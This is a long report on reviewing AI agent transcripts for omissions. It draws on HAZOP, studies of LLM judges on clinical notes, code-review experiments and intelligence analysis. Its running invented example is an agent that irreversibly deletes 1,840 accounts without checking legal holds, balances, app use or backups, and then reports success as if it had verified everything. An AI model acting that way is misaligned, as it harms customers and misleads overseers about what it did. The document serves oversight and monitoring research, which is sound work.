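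A University of Idaho textbook describes the procedure. The team combines one property of the process, such as flow, with a guide word: "more", "less", "none", "reverse", "as well as", "part of" or "other than". For flow, "none" means no flow and "reverse" means flow in the wrong direction. For each combination, the team works out possible causes and consequences, judges whether existing protections are adequate and suggests improvements. It goes through the guide words for one property before moving on to the next. Applied to time, the guide words produce deviations such as a late step, a skipped step and a missing action.

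A reviewer can apply the same words to the steps that a task plainly requires. For the deletion task, these are selecting accounts, deleting them and confirming the result. With "other than", the reviewer asks whether the selection query could pick accounts other than inactive ones. With "as well as", they ask what else disappears when an account is deleted. With "late", they ask whether a safeguard could come after the deletion.

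### The list for the account deletion

With all three sources, the reference list might look like this:

| Closed check | Where the item comes from | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Did the agent confirm that a backup restores before the first deletion? | Company procedure; "none" and "late" | Absent |
| Did it compare the accounts with the legal-hold register? | Completeness test, from the register; "as well as" | Absent |
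| Did it look for unspent balances? | Completeness test, from the finance ledger; "as well as" | Absent |
| Did it look for activity in the app? | Completeness test, from the app's usage records; "other than" | Absent |
| Did it consider deactivating the accounts first, so that the company could reverse a mistake? | "Reverse" | Absent |
| Did it compare 1,840 with the number of accounts the company expected? | "More" | Absent |
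| Did it deal with copies of the accounts in other systems? | "Part of" | Unclear, because an automatic job may handle them |
| Did it confirm that the rows were gone? | "None", applied to confirmation | Present |

The written procedure yields only one of the four original gaps, and the completeness test yields the other three. Guide words lead to all four and suggest further items, but they depend on what the reviewer already knows. For example, "other than" leads to app-only customers only if the reviewer knows that the company has an app. The completeness test also depends on somebody knowing that the hold register exists. Because the example is invented, it doesn't show how many omissions each source would uncover in practice.

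### What an incomplete list costs

Let c be the list's coverage, which is the share of the run's omissions that appear on the list. Let a be the accuracy of the checks, which here means the share of those listed omissions that the reviewer correctly marks absent. Then, roughly:

detection ≈ c × a

If the list covers 70% of the omissions and the reviewer catches 80% of those, the reviewer finds 0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of all omissions. Perfect checking would raise this only to 70%, because the reviewer can't check for items that aren't on the list.

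The formula assumes that a reviewer finds nothing outside the list. If the reviewer catches a share u of the unlisted omissions by ordinary reading, the total share caught becomes c × a + (1 − c) × u. With u at 10%, the total in the example rises from 56% to 59%.

A list may also lower u by making reviewers less attentive to anything not on it. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested something close to this with internet technical standards. Language models judged answers that cited a standard and had to detect when a newer standard had replaced it. The prompts included the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents. In some conditions they also included an entry from a record of replacements, after the researchers had deleted half of the record's 48 links.

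On the 24 faults whose link was missing, every model did worse with the record than without it. Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 from the documents alone and one with the record. GPT-5.5 fell from 23 to 9, Claude Opus 4.5 from 17 to 9, and Gemma 4 26B from 13 to none. The models had the same documents each time, so they evidently relied on the incomplete record instead of making their own comparison.

Warning that the record was incomplete, or labeling it an unverified note, restored most of the lost catches for the three larger models, although the gain for Claude was not statistically significant. Gemma recovered at most 5 of its 13 lost catches. False alarms about standards that a newer document had updated but not replaced also returned where the catches did.

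In its main form, this record listed the replaced standard as still in force. A reference list contains no claim about the items it leaves out, so its effect may be weaker. But catches also fell when the entry contained only the true statement that no replacement was recorded. It therefore seems wise to label every reference list as incomplete and to have someone who hasn't seen the list do the final open reading.

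### Model judges on clinical notes

The most detailed test of listing and then checking comes from medicine. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues examined whether a language model can tell when an AI-written clinical note omits something established in the consultation. The lead author, Sebastian Fox, works for Composo, which builds tools for evaluating AI, and the study recommends a pipeline that the team itself designed. The team has published its prompts, test pairs and verdicts, except those that involve text from commercial products.

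The test pairs come from 117 acted, simulated or scripted consultations. Models listed the facts each consultation established, with a supporting quotation for each fact, and the team built clean notes from these lists. It then made flawed versions of the notes, each with one fact removed, added or altered, to produce 500 pairs. The team excluded five pairs from scoring because an automatic prompt optimiser had trained on their consultations. The remaining pairs contained 293 notes with an omission, 202 with an added or altered statement, and 112 clean notes.

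Removing a fact completely was difficult because clinical notes repeat information. Of the facts, 32% appeared in more than one place, and only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal passed verification. The benchmark therefore records how much of each removed fact remains in the note. Nothing remains in 150 of the notes, a fragment remains in 86, and a full restatement remains elsewhere in 57.

Fox and colleagues first tested eight simple judges, all using GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off. Each judge was prompted to check the note either for faithfulness to the consultation alone or for completeness as well, gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score from 0 to 10, and answered either once or eight times. Their paired win rates, for which chance is 0.5, ranged from 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only from 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

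They did no better on single notes. The two judges that gave yes-or-no answers about completeness flagged 40% to 42% of the notes with omissions, but also 32% of the clean ones. The best of the judges that gave scores flagged 8.3% of the notes with omissions and 6.5% of the clean ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The gap also appeared when Gemini 3.1 Pro judged the notes with two of the same prompts (0.95 and 0.96 against 0.55 and 0.68). But Gemini detected 19.9% of notes with omissions, with a 2.1% false alarm rate, so the near-zero detection on single notes is partly due to the first model.

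### Remedies that failed

Fox and colleagues tried five kinds of remedy. Adding completeness to the question raised the win rate on omissions by about 0.05 on average, as did asking for a score instead of a verdict. Asking eight times raised it by about 0.04. These changes mostly made the judges flag more or fewer notes, both flawed and clean, without separating the two.

Rewording the prompt helped a little. The prompt for Composo's production judge included an instruction that omissions are not errors. Deleting that instruction lowered the win rate from 0.518 to 0.505. Adding an instruction to report significant omissions raised it to 0.556 and raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. A reviewer's prompt should therefore ask for omissions explicitly, but a win rate of 0.556 is still close to chance.

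The fifth remedy was GEPA, an optimiser in which one model reads the judge's mistakes and rewrites the judge's prompt. In the most careful of three attempts, a rewritten prompt gained 5.2 points of win rate on the 20 consultations used to select it. That gain came from only 8 pairs that improved, against 3 that got worse. On 47 consultations the optimiser had never seen, the rewritten prompt did 2.3 points worse than the original. Anyone who tunes a review prompt on a handful of transcripts could easily mistake a similar gain for a real improvement.

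These failures probably occur because an omission leaves no text to examine. Fox and colleagues cite AbsenceBench, an earlier test outside medicine, in which models found missing passages more easily when researchers marked each gap with a placeholder. A reviewer can't add such placeholders without already knowing where the gaps are. But a reference list can help in a similar way, because each item gives the judge something specific to look for.

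The items have to be concrete. A judge that split the question into general criteria reached only 0.568 on omissions. One that drew up roughly 25 checklist items from the consultation reached 0.647, and one that listed about 62 facts and checked each against the note reached 0.817. But the 62-fact version was useless as a detector because it flagged 98.7% of clean notes for leaving out facts that no real note would include.

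### Extract, audit and check

The team's pipeline keeps the list and tries to remove the unwarranted flags:

1. **Extract.** A model reads the consultation, without the note, and writes a numbered list of important facts with evidence for each. The lists averaged 39 facts.
2. **Audit.** A second model removes unsupported or duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. This left about 38.
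3. **Check.** A third model receives the note and the list, and marks each numbered fact as fully present, partly present or absent. It doesn't see the grades, because knowing that a fact is critical might change how hard it looks.
4. **Look again.** A model reconsiders every fact marked absent. It can reverse the verdict only by quoting text that actually occurs in the note.
5. **Decide.** The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is absent.

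The software enforces the separation between the list and the note. Before the first two stages run, it takes three 120-character samples from each note and stops if any of them appears in the prompt.

The final rule has a large effect on how many omissions are detected. Clean notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average and notes with an omission 92.9%, because one missing fact among 38 barely changes the average. On the 47 consultations set aside for testing, a threshold on that average detected 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts detected 20.6% using the same verdicts, both with a 2.1% false-alarm rate. On the full set, the rule about critical facts detected 24.6% of omissions (72 of 293) and 39.7% of those graded critical, with a 2.7% false-alarm rate (3 of 112).

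Flagging more facts does not solve the problem. When the rule also covered supporting facts, detection rose to 59.0% but false alarms rose to 35.7%. A version of the pipeline without the audit has no grades, so it must flag a note whenever any fact is absent. It flagged 72.3% of clean notes. If errors are independent, a 3% chance of an unwarranted "absent" on each of the 39 facts is enough to produce a rate about this high.

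The second look reversed 79 of 299 "absent" verdicts, but detection at the level of whole notes hardly changed.

Fox and colleagues also separated the effect of the list from the effect of the closed checks. A plain judge scored 0.570 on omissions in the 47 test consultations. When it was given the audited list but asked for one overall score, it reached 0.634. The cheaper pipeline, which gives a verdict on each fact, reached 0.786. So having a list produced about a third of the improvement, and answering it item by item produced the rest. A reviewer who writes a good list but only keeps it in mind while reading the transcript, without checking each item, would probably lose much of the benefit.

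### The same procedure in one prompt, and the role of reasoning

GEPA's first attempt had produced a prompt that tells the judge to list the important facts and then check whether the note contains them. None of the starting prompts included that procedure. With reasoning switched off, the new prompt looked like another failure, with a detection rate of 23.0% and a false alarm rate of 21.9%, because the model had no room to make the list.

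With a large reasoning budget and no other change, the prompt gave most clean notes a score of exactly 10 out of 10, so the team could flag any note that scored lower. Using the majority result of three runs, it detected 36.9% of notes with omissions and 58.9% of critical omissions, with a false alarm rate of 6.2%. One run cost about a tenth as much as the full pipeline ($0.046 a note against $0.45). The prompt includes a request for a list of omissions, but the flag depends only on the score. A flag from the pipeline includes the missing fact, such as an allergy to clindamycin, which a clinician can check in seconds.

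| Method, on the full set | Win rate, added or altered | Win rate, omissions | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight simple judges | 0.939 | 0.634 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Checklist of about 25 items | 0.744 | 0.647 | 67.7% | 50.9% |
| Pipeline, any critical fact absent | 0.661 | 0.795 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 0.978 | 0.670 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The pipeline is poor at detecting invented content, because adding a false statement doesn't make any listed fact go missing. A reviewer who relies on a reference list therefore needs a separate check for errors of commission.

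Reasoning helped some prompts much more than others. These are the win rates on omissions in the 47 test consultations, several of them from a single run:

| Prompt | No reasoning | High reasoning budget |
|---|---|---|
| Plain judge asked about faithfulness and completeness | 0.570 | 0.670 |
| The same judge with the audited fact list | 0.634 | 0.699 |
| Hand-written omission prompt with eight examples | 0.635 | 0.649 |
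| GEPA's inventory prompt | 0.546 | 0.669 |

Even the best of these is below the 0.786 that the cheaper pipeline reached without reasoning, so extra thinking doesn't replace item-by-item checks. The table also weakens the case for treating the inventory prompt as independent evidence that listing and checking works, as Fox and colleagues do. With the same reasoning budget, the plain judge did just as well without being told to make an inventory (0.670 against 0.669). The inventory prompt's advantage is its usable threshold, and nobody tested whether the plain judge would have one too. The pipeline is much better evidence for listing and checking.

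The pipeline's lead over a plain judge also shrinks with a stronger model. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the checker, the pipeline detected 22.1% of notes with omissions in the test consultations, compared with 16.5% for a plain Gemini judge at the same 2.1% false-alarm rate.

### Is the result circular?

The benchmark's omission labels come from listing facts from a consultation and looking for each one in the note. The winning pipeline uses the same method, and it extracts facts with the same model that built the benchmark's fact lists. It might therefore win because it resembles the process that produced the labels.

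Fox and colleagues reply that the 62-fact judge, which uses different prompts and a different model for extraction, scored 0.801 on the same test pairs, matching the best of the pipeline's three runs. They also tested the extraction method on consultations they had scripted themselves, where it recovered 646 of the 650 facts the human writers had listed. Fox, a physician, then compared verdicts on ten notes where the pipeline and the best simple judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict came from which, and sided with the pipeline every time.

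These replies address the concern about shared prompts and models. They don't settle whether independent clinicians would count the benchmark's omissions as faults, which is the main open question acknowledged in the study. The 62-fact judge also lists facts from the consultation, so it relies on the same disputed assumption.

Notes from three commercial products offer better evidence because nobody planted the errors. A panel of models had verified an omission in 87 notes. The pipeline flagged 45 of them, and in 34 of those it identified a fact that matched the panel's finding, based on a rough comparison of wording. However, the same team ran the panel, and both methods raised far more false alarms on these notes than on the benchmark.

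### Facts that survive somewhere else

Both methods fail when a note omits the main statement of a fact but mentions the fact elsewhere. The pipeline flagged none of the 57 notes of this kind. The single prompt flagged four (7.0%), about the same as its false-alarm rate on clean notes. More reasoning did not help.

Fox and colleagues argue that the omissions these judges don't flag still matter, even though the fact remains in the note. In 55 of 61 such pairs, the surviving mention was under a different heading, so a clinician who read only the expected section would miss it. They suggest checking each section separately, but did not test this.

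Agent transcripts have a similar problem, with more serious consequences. Suppose the deletion agent had written "some of these accounts may be under legal hold" in its reasoning and then deleted them anyway. A reviewer asked "Does the transcript mention legal holds?" would mark the item as present. A check should therefore specify the action, where it should be recorded and what it must come before, as in "Does the log contain a query to the hold register before the first deletion?"

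### What changes when the task is an agent's

A consultation contains the facts that belong in the note, so a model can build a nearly complete list of them by reading it. An agent's task often provides much less information. For example, an instruction to delete accounts that have been inactive for 24 months doesn't mention that the company keeps a register of legal holds.

The clinical results are therefore an optimistic guide to coverage. If the pipeline's lists had lost 30% of their items at random, its detection rate would have fallen from 24.6% to about 17%. A model can draft a reference list for an agent's task, but models tend to omit items when they write lists. Standing checklists can supply items that recur across tasks, such as testing a backup. The remaining items depend on the setting, so the reviewer must give the list's author the company's policies, an inventory of its data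 systems and a way to ask the people who run them.

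## Checklists and assigned viewpoints: the evidence from code review

Software teams have used standing checklists to find missing items for half a century, and researchers have tested them in controlled experiments. In code review, a developer reads a colleague's change to a program before it goes into use. The review tool shows the lines the colleague added or removed. If the colleague forgot to check that a number is positive, no line shows the omission, and every line shown may be correct.

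Someone reading an agent's transcript is in much the same position as a code reviewer. The main difference is that a code reviewer can usually send the change back, whereas someone who reads the account-deletion transcript afterwards can only limit the damage.

### Missing, wrong and extra

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes a formal review procedure that IBM used. A team of about four people goes through a design or program together, and a moderator records each error as missing, wrong or extra. In this report's terms, missing items are omissions, and wrong or extra items are errors of commission. If the deletion agent had also emptied a mailing list that nobody mentioned, the moderator would record that error as extra.

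Fagan's sample questions for one kind of design inspection include 14 about missing logic, four about wrong logic and one about extra logic. The questions are narrow, such as whether the program restores the registers (small stores inside the processor) when it exits. Most of the logic errors that inspectors found in one insurance program were missing items. Fagan justified such lists by saying that people "have to be taught or prompted to find errors effectively".

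The distinction between "wrong" and "missing" can be unclear. One of Fagan's example reports classifies a design's failure to allow for a full stop in a surname as "wrong", though "missing" would fit just as well. The deletion agent's query is similarly ambiguous, because it used a bad measure of inactivity and also left out the app. Any count of omissions therefore depends partly on who classifies the errors.

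### Where the search starts

Basili and Selby (1985), in *Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, reported results for omissions separately. They asked 32 professional programmers and 42 students to find faults in small programs. There were four programs with 34 faults between them, of which 10 were omissions. Each person used three techniques, each on a different program:

| Technique | What people did | Omissions found | Commissions found |
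|---|---|---|---|
| Code reading | Worked out what the program does, part by part, and compared that with its specification | 56% | 54% |
| Functional testing | Wrote tests from the specification without seeing the code | 61% | 54% |
| Structural testing | Wrote tests from the code, aiming to run every statement, and saw the specification only afterwards | 39% | 44% |

Averaged over the techniques, the programmers found 52% of the omissions and 51% of the commissions, so omissions were no harder to find overall. The same was true for the physicians who reviewed AI-drafted messages. But the programmers had a written specification to compare against, which reviewers of an agent's run often lack.

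The technique mattered more. Structural testers did worse on both kinds of fault, especially omissions, and in 44% of cases they found no omissions. Basili and Selby had expected this, because testers who derive tests from the existing code have no reason to test for code that isn't there. Testers ran 97% of the programs' statements on average, but the share they ran did not correlate with the number of faults they found.

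The structural testers received the specification only after they could no longer run new tests, so they could only compare it with the output they already had. This is decent evidence for writing the reference list before opening the transcript. A reviewer who studies every line and then looks up the company's procedure is following the same order as the structural testers. The evidence is limited because there were few omissions, and the programs were short and had no explanatory comments.

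### Giving each reader a job

A checklist lists what reviewers should think about but may leave them to decide how to look. In *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*, Porter, Votta and Basili (1995) had 48 people at a university look for defects in requirements documents, which describe what a planned system must do. One document was for a water-level monitor and the other for a car's cruise control. Some people read without guidance, some used a checklist, and the rest followed a scenario, which is a step-by-step procedure aimed at one class of defect. One of the three scenarios was for ambiguous or missing information.

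Scenario readers found about 35% more defects than the others. According to the summary in *Are the Perspectives Really Different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000), they did better on the defects that their scenarios targeted and about as well as other readers on the rest. So focusing on one class of defect did not make them miss more of the others. In Shah and colleagues' test, by contrast, an incomplete record made models miss faults that they could otherwise find.

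The checklist readers did no better than people with no guidance. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers and got the same results (*Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*). A third experiment, with 30 people in Bari, also found no benefit from the checklist.

The advantage of scenarios was less consistent. The Bari experiment and one with 24 people in Linköping found none. At Strathclyde, 50 people did better with scenarios on the cruise-control document but not on the other. A later analysis of the combined results suggested that the American readers knew the notation better and were more used to cars with cruise control. Nobody could test this with the existing data. If it is right, a scenario mostly helps people who already know enough to follow it well.

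#### Reading as a tester, designer or user

Perspective-based reading assigns each reviewer the viewpoint of someone who will later use the document. The designer sketches a design from it, the tester writes tests and the user drafts a manual. Each also answers questions along the way, such as whether the tester has all the information needed to identify what to test for each requirement and how to judge the result. A tester who can't write a test because the maximum withdrawal is missing from the document has found an omission without being told to look for one.

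*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*, by Basili, Green and colleagues, reports a test of this with professional developers at NASA. After a pilot with 12 people, 14 took part in the main run in 1995. They read two general documents, for a cash machine and a parking garage, and 13 of them also read two NASA documents about flight dynamics. The researchers had planted defects in all four. They then simulated three-person teams by pooling the findings of people who had worked alone.

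| Documents, 1995 run | Individuals, usual method | Individuals, assigned viewpoint | Simulated teams, usual method | Simulated teams, assigned viewpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 24.6% | 32.1% | 48.2% | 62.4% |
| NASA | 47.2% | 51.2% | 79.3% | 85.3% |

All of these gains are statistically significant except the one for individuals on NASA documents. But everyone used their usual method on the first day and the new one on the second, and no control group repeated the usual method, so some of the improvement may be due to practice.

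The purpose of assigning viewpoints is that different people should find different defects, and the evidence for this is weak. If each of three people independently finds a share p of the defects, together they find:

team share = 1 − (1 − p)³

On the general documents, better individual scores alone would raise the team share by 11.5 percentage points, and the actual rise was 14.2. On the NASA documents, the formula gives a rise of 3.1 points, and the actual rise was 6.0. This leaves about three points in each case for the effect of different viewpoints. The calculation is rough because real readers tend to find the same easy defects, but it suggests that most of the gain came from individuals reading better.

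Regnell and colleagues tested the assumption by dividing 30 students equally among the three viewpoints, using the same two general documents. The groups did not differ significantly in how many defects they found, how quickly they found them or which ones they found. A simulation indicated that 30 people were enough to detect fairly small differences. An earlier experiment with 51 people in Kaiserslautern found that assigned viewpoints improved detection, but that no viewpoint was better than another at finding a particular class of defect.

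The most likely explanation is that having to produce something, such as a test or a design, makes people read more carefully, whatever the product is. More instructions don't necessarily help. In a study of 48 people in Trondheim, those given more detailed procedures took longer than those given the original ones, reported fewer possible defects and did not find more real ones. Some people also abandon the procedure. One reader admitted, "I reverted to what I normally do." Among NASA developers, the less experienced seemed to follow the procedure more closely.

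### Missing input checks

The experiments so far mixed omissions with other defects. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, studied only one omission, failing to check the data users send. They asked 146 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to a system for managing employees' vacations. One version of the change inserted an employee's ID directly into a database command, which allowed SQL injection, a well-known attack in which someone types in extra instructions. The other accepted a quantity without checking its limits, so someone could gain by entering a negative number.

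Reviewers were much better at noticing the missing check in the first version. Both versions lacked the same kind of safeguard, but the first contained a type of database command that many developers have learned to distrust, while the second had only an ordinary-looking number. As with the radiologists looking for missing words, a clue on the page made the omission easier to find.

Braz and colleagues then told the participants that the code contained a vulnerability, without saying what kind, and let them look again. Many who had missed it now found it, so they had the knowledge but hadn't used it. However, 60 of the 146 participants (41%) still did not find it. A general alert seems to help people recall what they know, but it can't supply a specific question they would never have thought to ask.

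A follow-up, *Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022), tested whether a checklist could do that. It divided 150 participants into four groups. The first simply reviewed the code, while the other three were asked to look for security problems. The third group also received a general security checklist, and the fourth received a shorter one tailored to the code and its flaws. The software warned participants who had a checklist if they tried to finish without answering every item.

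People who were asked to focus on security were eight times more likely to detect the flaws. Neither checklist significantly improved detection further, even though the tailored one covered the problems in the code.

This result is discouraging for checklists, but it provides little evidence about omissions. The planted flaws, an error message that revealed sensitive information and an outdated encryption method, were both visible in the code, so a reader who was thinking about security had something to notice. When a legal-hold query is missing, there is nothing comparable to notice, and Fox and colleagues' results suggest that item-by-item questions matter more in that situation, at least for language models. None of these experiments tested a tailored checklist on people looking for a missing step.

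### Reviews of AI-written code

Recent research on AI-written code provides more evidence about how people review than about what they miss. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on AI-generated code than on human-written code. They may have examined it more closely, or it may have needed more work. Human reviewers also commented on more topics than AI reviewers did, including testing and whether they understood the change. More than 95% of the AI reviewers' comments were about defects or improvements to the code.

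*A Governance Methodology Layer for AI-Assisted Software Development* (2026) describes a single case in which a person missed an omission. An AI system wrote 163 lines of code that included an allowlist (a list of permitted items). The code passed its automated tests and a developer approved it. A structured review then found that five common AI tools were missing from the list. Reading an allowlist line by line is a poor way to check it, because every entry can be correct while the list is incomplete.

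The same work reports that a panel of three reviewer personas found 84% of the defects in five in-house documents and programs, compared with 57% for a single review session. This is weak support for assigned viewpoints, since three reviewers with the same instructions would probably also find more defects than one.

### How to write the checklist

These results favor questions that make the reviewer do something. For example, a reviewer has to open the log to answer "Which query compared the selected records with the hold register, and how many matches did it return?" Having to provide evidence serves the same purpose as the tester's tests and the designer's sketch. The question also has to include any knowledge the reviewer may not recall, because a reviewer who doesn't know a rule can't see that a run broke it. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), AI reviewers caught anywhere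 from none to all of the planted bugs, depending on how obscure the relevant domain knowledge was.

The reasons to keep a checklist short are mostly practical, since long lists take time and Fagan observed that inspection teams become less effective after about two hours. But Braz and colleagues' shorter list did not significantly outperform the longer one, so brevity alone won't make people use a list well. The best way to keep a standing list short is to include only steps that recur across tasks and whose omission would have serious consequences, and to leave the rest to the reference list for the particular task.

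Reviewers who have different knowledge should answer different items. The experiments provide little support for telling similar people to take different viewpoints. Regnell and colleagues' students had similar training, and in the 1995 run the NASA developers received their viewpoints at random. A company's lawyer and its database administrator, by contrast, already know about different risks. Assigning the legal-hold question to the lawyer should therefore help more than asking a second administrator to "think like a lawyer", although none of these experiments tested that.

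For each checklist item, the team should also decide beforehand whether an absence blocks approval or only calls for an explanation. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), one AI model approved 28 incorrect code changes at its high-effort setting, and in 16 of those reviews it had named the defect. A reviewer who marks a backup test absent and then approves the run makes a similar mistake.

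Finally, reviewers have to keep updating the checklist. Fagan recommended starting with a trial inspection, sorting the errors by type and cause, and revising the questions as new findings came in. For agent transcripts, the most useful findings are omissions that a review missed and somebody discovered later, because they show where the checklist was incomplete.

### A checklist for agents that delete or change records

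The list below applies to any task in which an agent deletes or changes many records. The last column gives the answers for the account-deletion run.

| Closed check | Evidence needed for "present" | Who should answer | Account deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Before the first change, did the agent confirm its selection against a second source? | A query to a system that did not supply the original selection, and its result | Someone who knows how customers use the service | Absent: only web logins |
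| 2. Before the first change, did it look for records that the organization must keep? | A query to the register of holds, and the number of matches | Legal | Absent |
| 3. Before the first change, did it look for money or other obligations attached to the records? | A query to the relevant ledger, and its result | Finance | Absent |
| 4. Before the first change, did it prove that a backup can be restored? | A test restore, and a comparison with the original data | Database administrator | Absent |
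| 5. Before the first change, did it compare the number of records with a limit that somebody had set? | The limit, who set it, and the comparison | Whoever requested the task | Absent: no limit appears |
| 6. After the last change, did it check the result in the database itself? | A query made after the change, and its result | Any reviewer | Present: the row count |

The first four items reveal the four gaps in the original example. The first item doesn't mention the app, but it helps a reviewer who has never heard of the app see that the agent relied on a single source and ask whether customers use the service in any other way. As with the reference list, an invented example can't show how well the checklist would work in practice.

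A reviewer who found these absences before the deletion would stop the run. After the deletion, the reviewer can use the same answers to decide what to investigate first, and the administrator can check whether the latest backup works while it is still available.

### How a checklist fails

People can complete a checklist without looking. Suppose the agent had run a command to show the last backup's status, and the result was "failed". A reviewer who searches the log for "backup" would find the command and might mark item 4 present. Software that requires an answer to every question, as in the 2022 experiment, doesn't prevent this. Requiring the reviewer to copy the result into the form makes this mistake harder to make, because the word "failed" would then be on the form. It also lets a second person check the answer quickly.

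A reviewer's "present" can be honest and still misleading, because a check as weak as the row count satisfies item 6. Reviewers should therefore note what problems each piece of evidence could have revealed.

A completed checklist can also make people too confident about everything that isn't on it. Suppose the company's terms promise customers 30 days' notice before it closes an account. A more careful agent could pass all six checks and still delete the accounts without notifying anyone, and the completed checklist would make that run look thoroughly reviewed. Even without a checklist, people overestimate how many faults they have found. The professionals in Basili and Selby's experiment thought they had found 75% of the faults, but they had found 50%.

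The reviewer should therefore record "passed these six checks" instead of "nothing missing", and the final open reading is still necessary. Comparing two independent reviewers' findings can give a rough estimate of how much both missed, as a later section explains.

Once somebody discovers the missing notice, the team has to decide where to add a check for it. A seventh item would be clear, but a list that gains an item after every miss soon becomes too long for people to answer carefully. Adding "notice periods" to item 3 keeps the list at six items, but item 3 would then need evidence from two systems and probably answers from two people. If notice applies only to customer accounts, it belongs on the reference list for those tasks. If it applies to most of the records that the company's agents handle, it warrants its own item, and the team could drop one that the software can enforce, such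 as the limit on the number of records.

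## Techniques from intelligence analysis for finding unstated assumptions

People rarely write a checklist item to test something they take for granted. The deletion agent, the team that instructed it and the reviewer may all assume that a customer who never logs in on the website has left, and then no checklist will include an item to test that assumption.

Intelligence analysts have the same difficulty because they use the evidence they have to choose among several explanations, and the true one may be one that nobody listed. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran who shaped much of the training on this problem, used the pruned fault tree to warn analysts about it. Agencies now teach procedures for exposing assumptions, called structured analytic techniques. Four of them suit transcript review: the key assumptions check, analysis of competing hypotheses, devil's advocacy and the premortem. These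 techniques are well known, but much less well supported by evidence.

### The 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons

In October 2002, US intelligence agencies judged in an estimate titled *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme, had biological weapons and probably held up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched the country and concluded that Saddam Hussein had ordered his stockpiles destroyed in 1991. He wanted the United Nations to lift its sanctions, but he also wanted Iran to believe he was still armed, so he told almost nobody.

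The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of a 2005 report to the US President, says analysts' mistake was that their suspicion of Iraq "hardened into a presumption". It does not blame them for the suspicion itself, since Iraq had used chemical weapons, hidden a nuclear programme and obstructed inspectors. But in 12 years, the agencies produced no paper examining whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons. The intelligence officer responsible for the region said the idea was too far from analysts' understanding of Iraq to publish easily, even as a contrarian exercise.

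Analysts had not considered that explanation, so they fitted the evidence to the one they had. Iraq had tried to buy aluminium tubes of the same material and dimensions as those in rockets it had already declared to inspectors. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. When satellite images contradicted an informant's account of mobile weapons plants, analysts blamed Iraqi deception. They also saw signs of growing activity at suspected chemical weapons sites, unaware that satellites were photographing those sites more often.

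The estimate's treatment of Iraq's drones shows how an omission can mislead readers. It discussed the drones only as a way to deliver biological weapons. An analyst later explained that it left out other uses because the paper was about weapons. But the estimate didn't include this explanation, and the Commission points out that readers could easily conclude that analysts had considered the other uses and rejected them. The deletion agent's phrase "1,840 inactive accounts" can mislead in the same way, because it sounds as if the agent had ruled out activity elsewhere.

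Assumptions also became harder to see as analysts built on earlier work. The figure of 500 tons came largely from gaps in Iraq's accounts of its old stocks and from its capacity to produce more, but later judgments left out that uncertainty. In its covering letter, the WMD Commission says one of the main causes of the failure was that the agencies did not make clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions. An agent can hide an assumption in the same way within a single run, by naming a query result "inactive accounts" and then treating the name as a fact in each later step.

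The Commission thinks that seriously discussing the alternative probably would not have led analysts to the right answer, since Saddam behaved like someone with something to hide, but it would have made policymakers aware that other explanations were possible. A reviewer can often do the same by showing that a conclusion depends on an assumption nobody checked, even without knowing whether the assumption is false.

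### When missing evidence counts

An absence is informative only if the evidence would probably have turned up had the hypothesis been true. Let H be the hypothesis and E the evidence that someone looked for. The likelihood ratio measures how much the failure to find E should change the odds on H:

likelihood ratio = P(no E, if H is true) / P(no E, if H is false)

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

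Suppose a reviewer wants to know whether the deletion agent compared its accounts with the legal-hold register, and finds no recognisable query in the log. If the agent made the comparison, the log would contain such a query perhaps 95% of the time, and otherwise the query would be hidden inside a script. If it didn't, there would be no query. The likelihood ratio for a missing query is 0.05 / 1 = 0.05, so a reviewer who started at even odds should now put the chance that the agent checked at about 5%.

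Suppose H is that the agent thought about legal holds, and E is a mention of them in its written reasoning. Transcripts record little reasoning, so the chance of a mention might be only 20% even if the agent did think about them. The ratio is then 0.8 / 1 = 0.8, and finding no mention lowers the probability of H only from 50% to 44%. These percentages are invented, but a reviewer could estimate the first by running known checks and counting how often a search of the log finds them.

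US analysts twice drew the wrong conclusion from missing evidence about Iraq's weapons. In November 1990, they had detected no coordinated nuclear programme and judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a nuclear weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been much closer. They had put too much weight on the lack of evidence, which successful concealment could explain. By 2002, some analysts were making the opposite mistake, treating a lack of evidence as a sign of how well Iraq was hiding its weapons.

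The formula doesn't support that inference. If Iraq could hide its weapons perfectly, a search would find nothing whether or not they existed. The ratio would be 1, so finding nothing should leave the odds unchanged. Absence can count in favour of a hypothesis only if the evidence is *more* likely to appear when the hypothesis is false. A reviewer makes the same mistake by reasoning that such a careful agent must have checked the register without the transcript showing it.

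### The key assumptions check

Artner, Girven and Bruce, in *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, a 2016 study for the research organisation RAND, describe a CIA paper built around this technique. Its authors took a widely shared judgment, identified four assumptions behind it and examined each one. A reviewer can follow the same steps:

1. Write down the conclusion and list what must be true for it to hold.
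2. For each assumption, look for evidence on both sides and note what information is missing.
3. Work out what would follow if the assumption were wrong.
4. Ask whether it used to be true but no longer is.
5. Record how confident you are in it and how much the conclusion depends on it.

For the account deletion, the conclusion is the agent's claim that it deleted 1,840 inactive accounts and verified the result. The user also needs the deletion to have done no harm.

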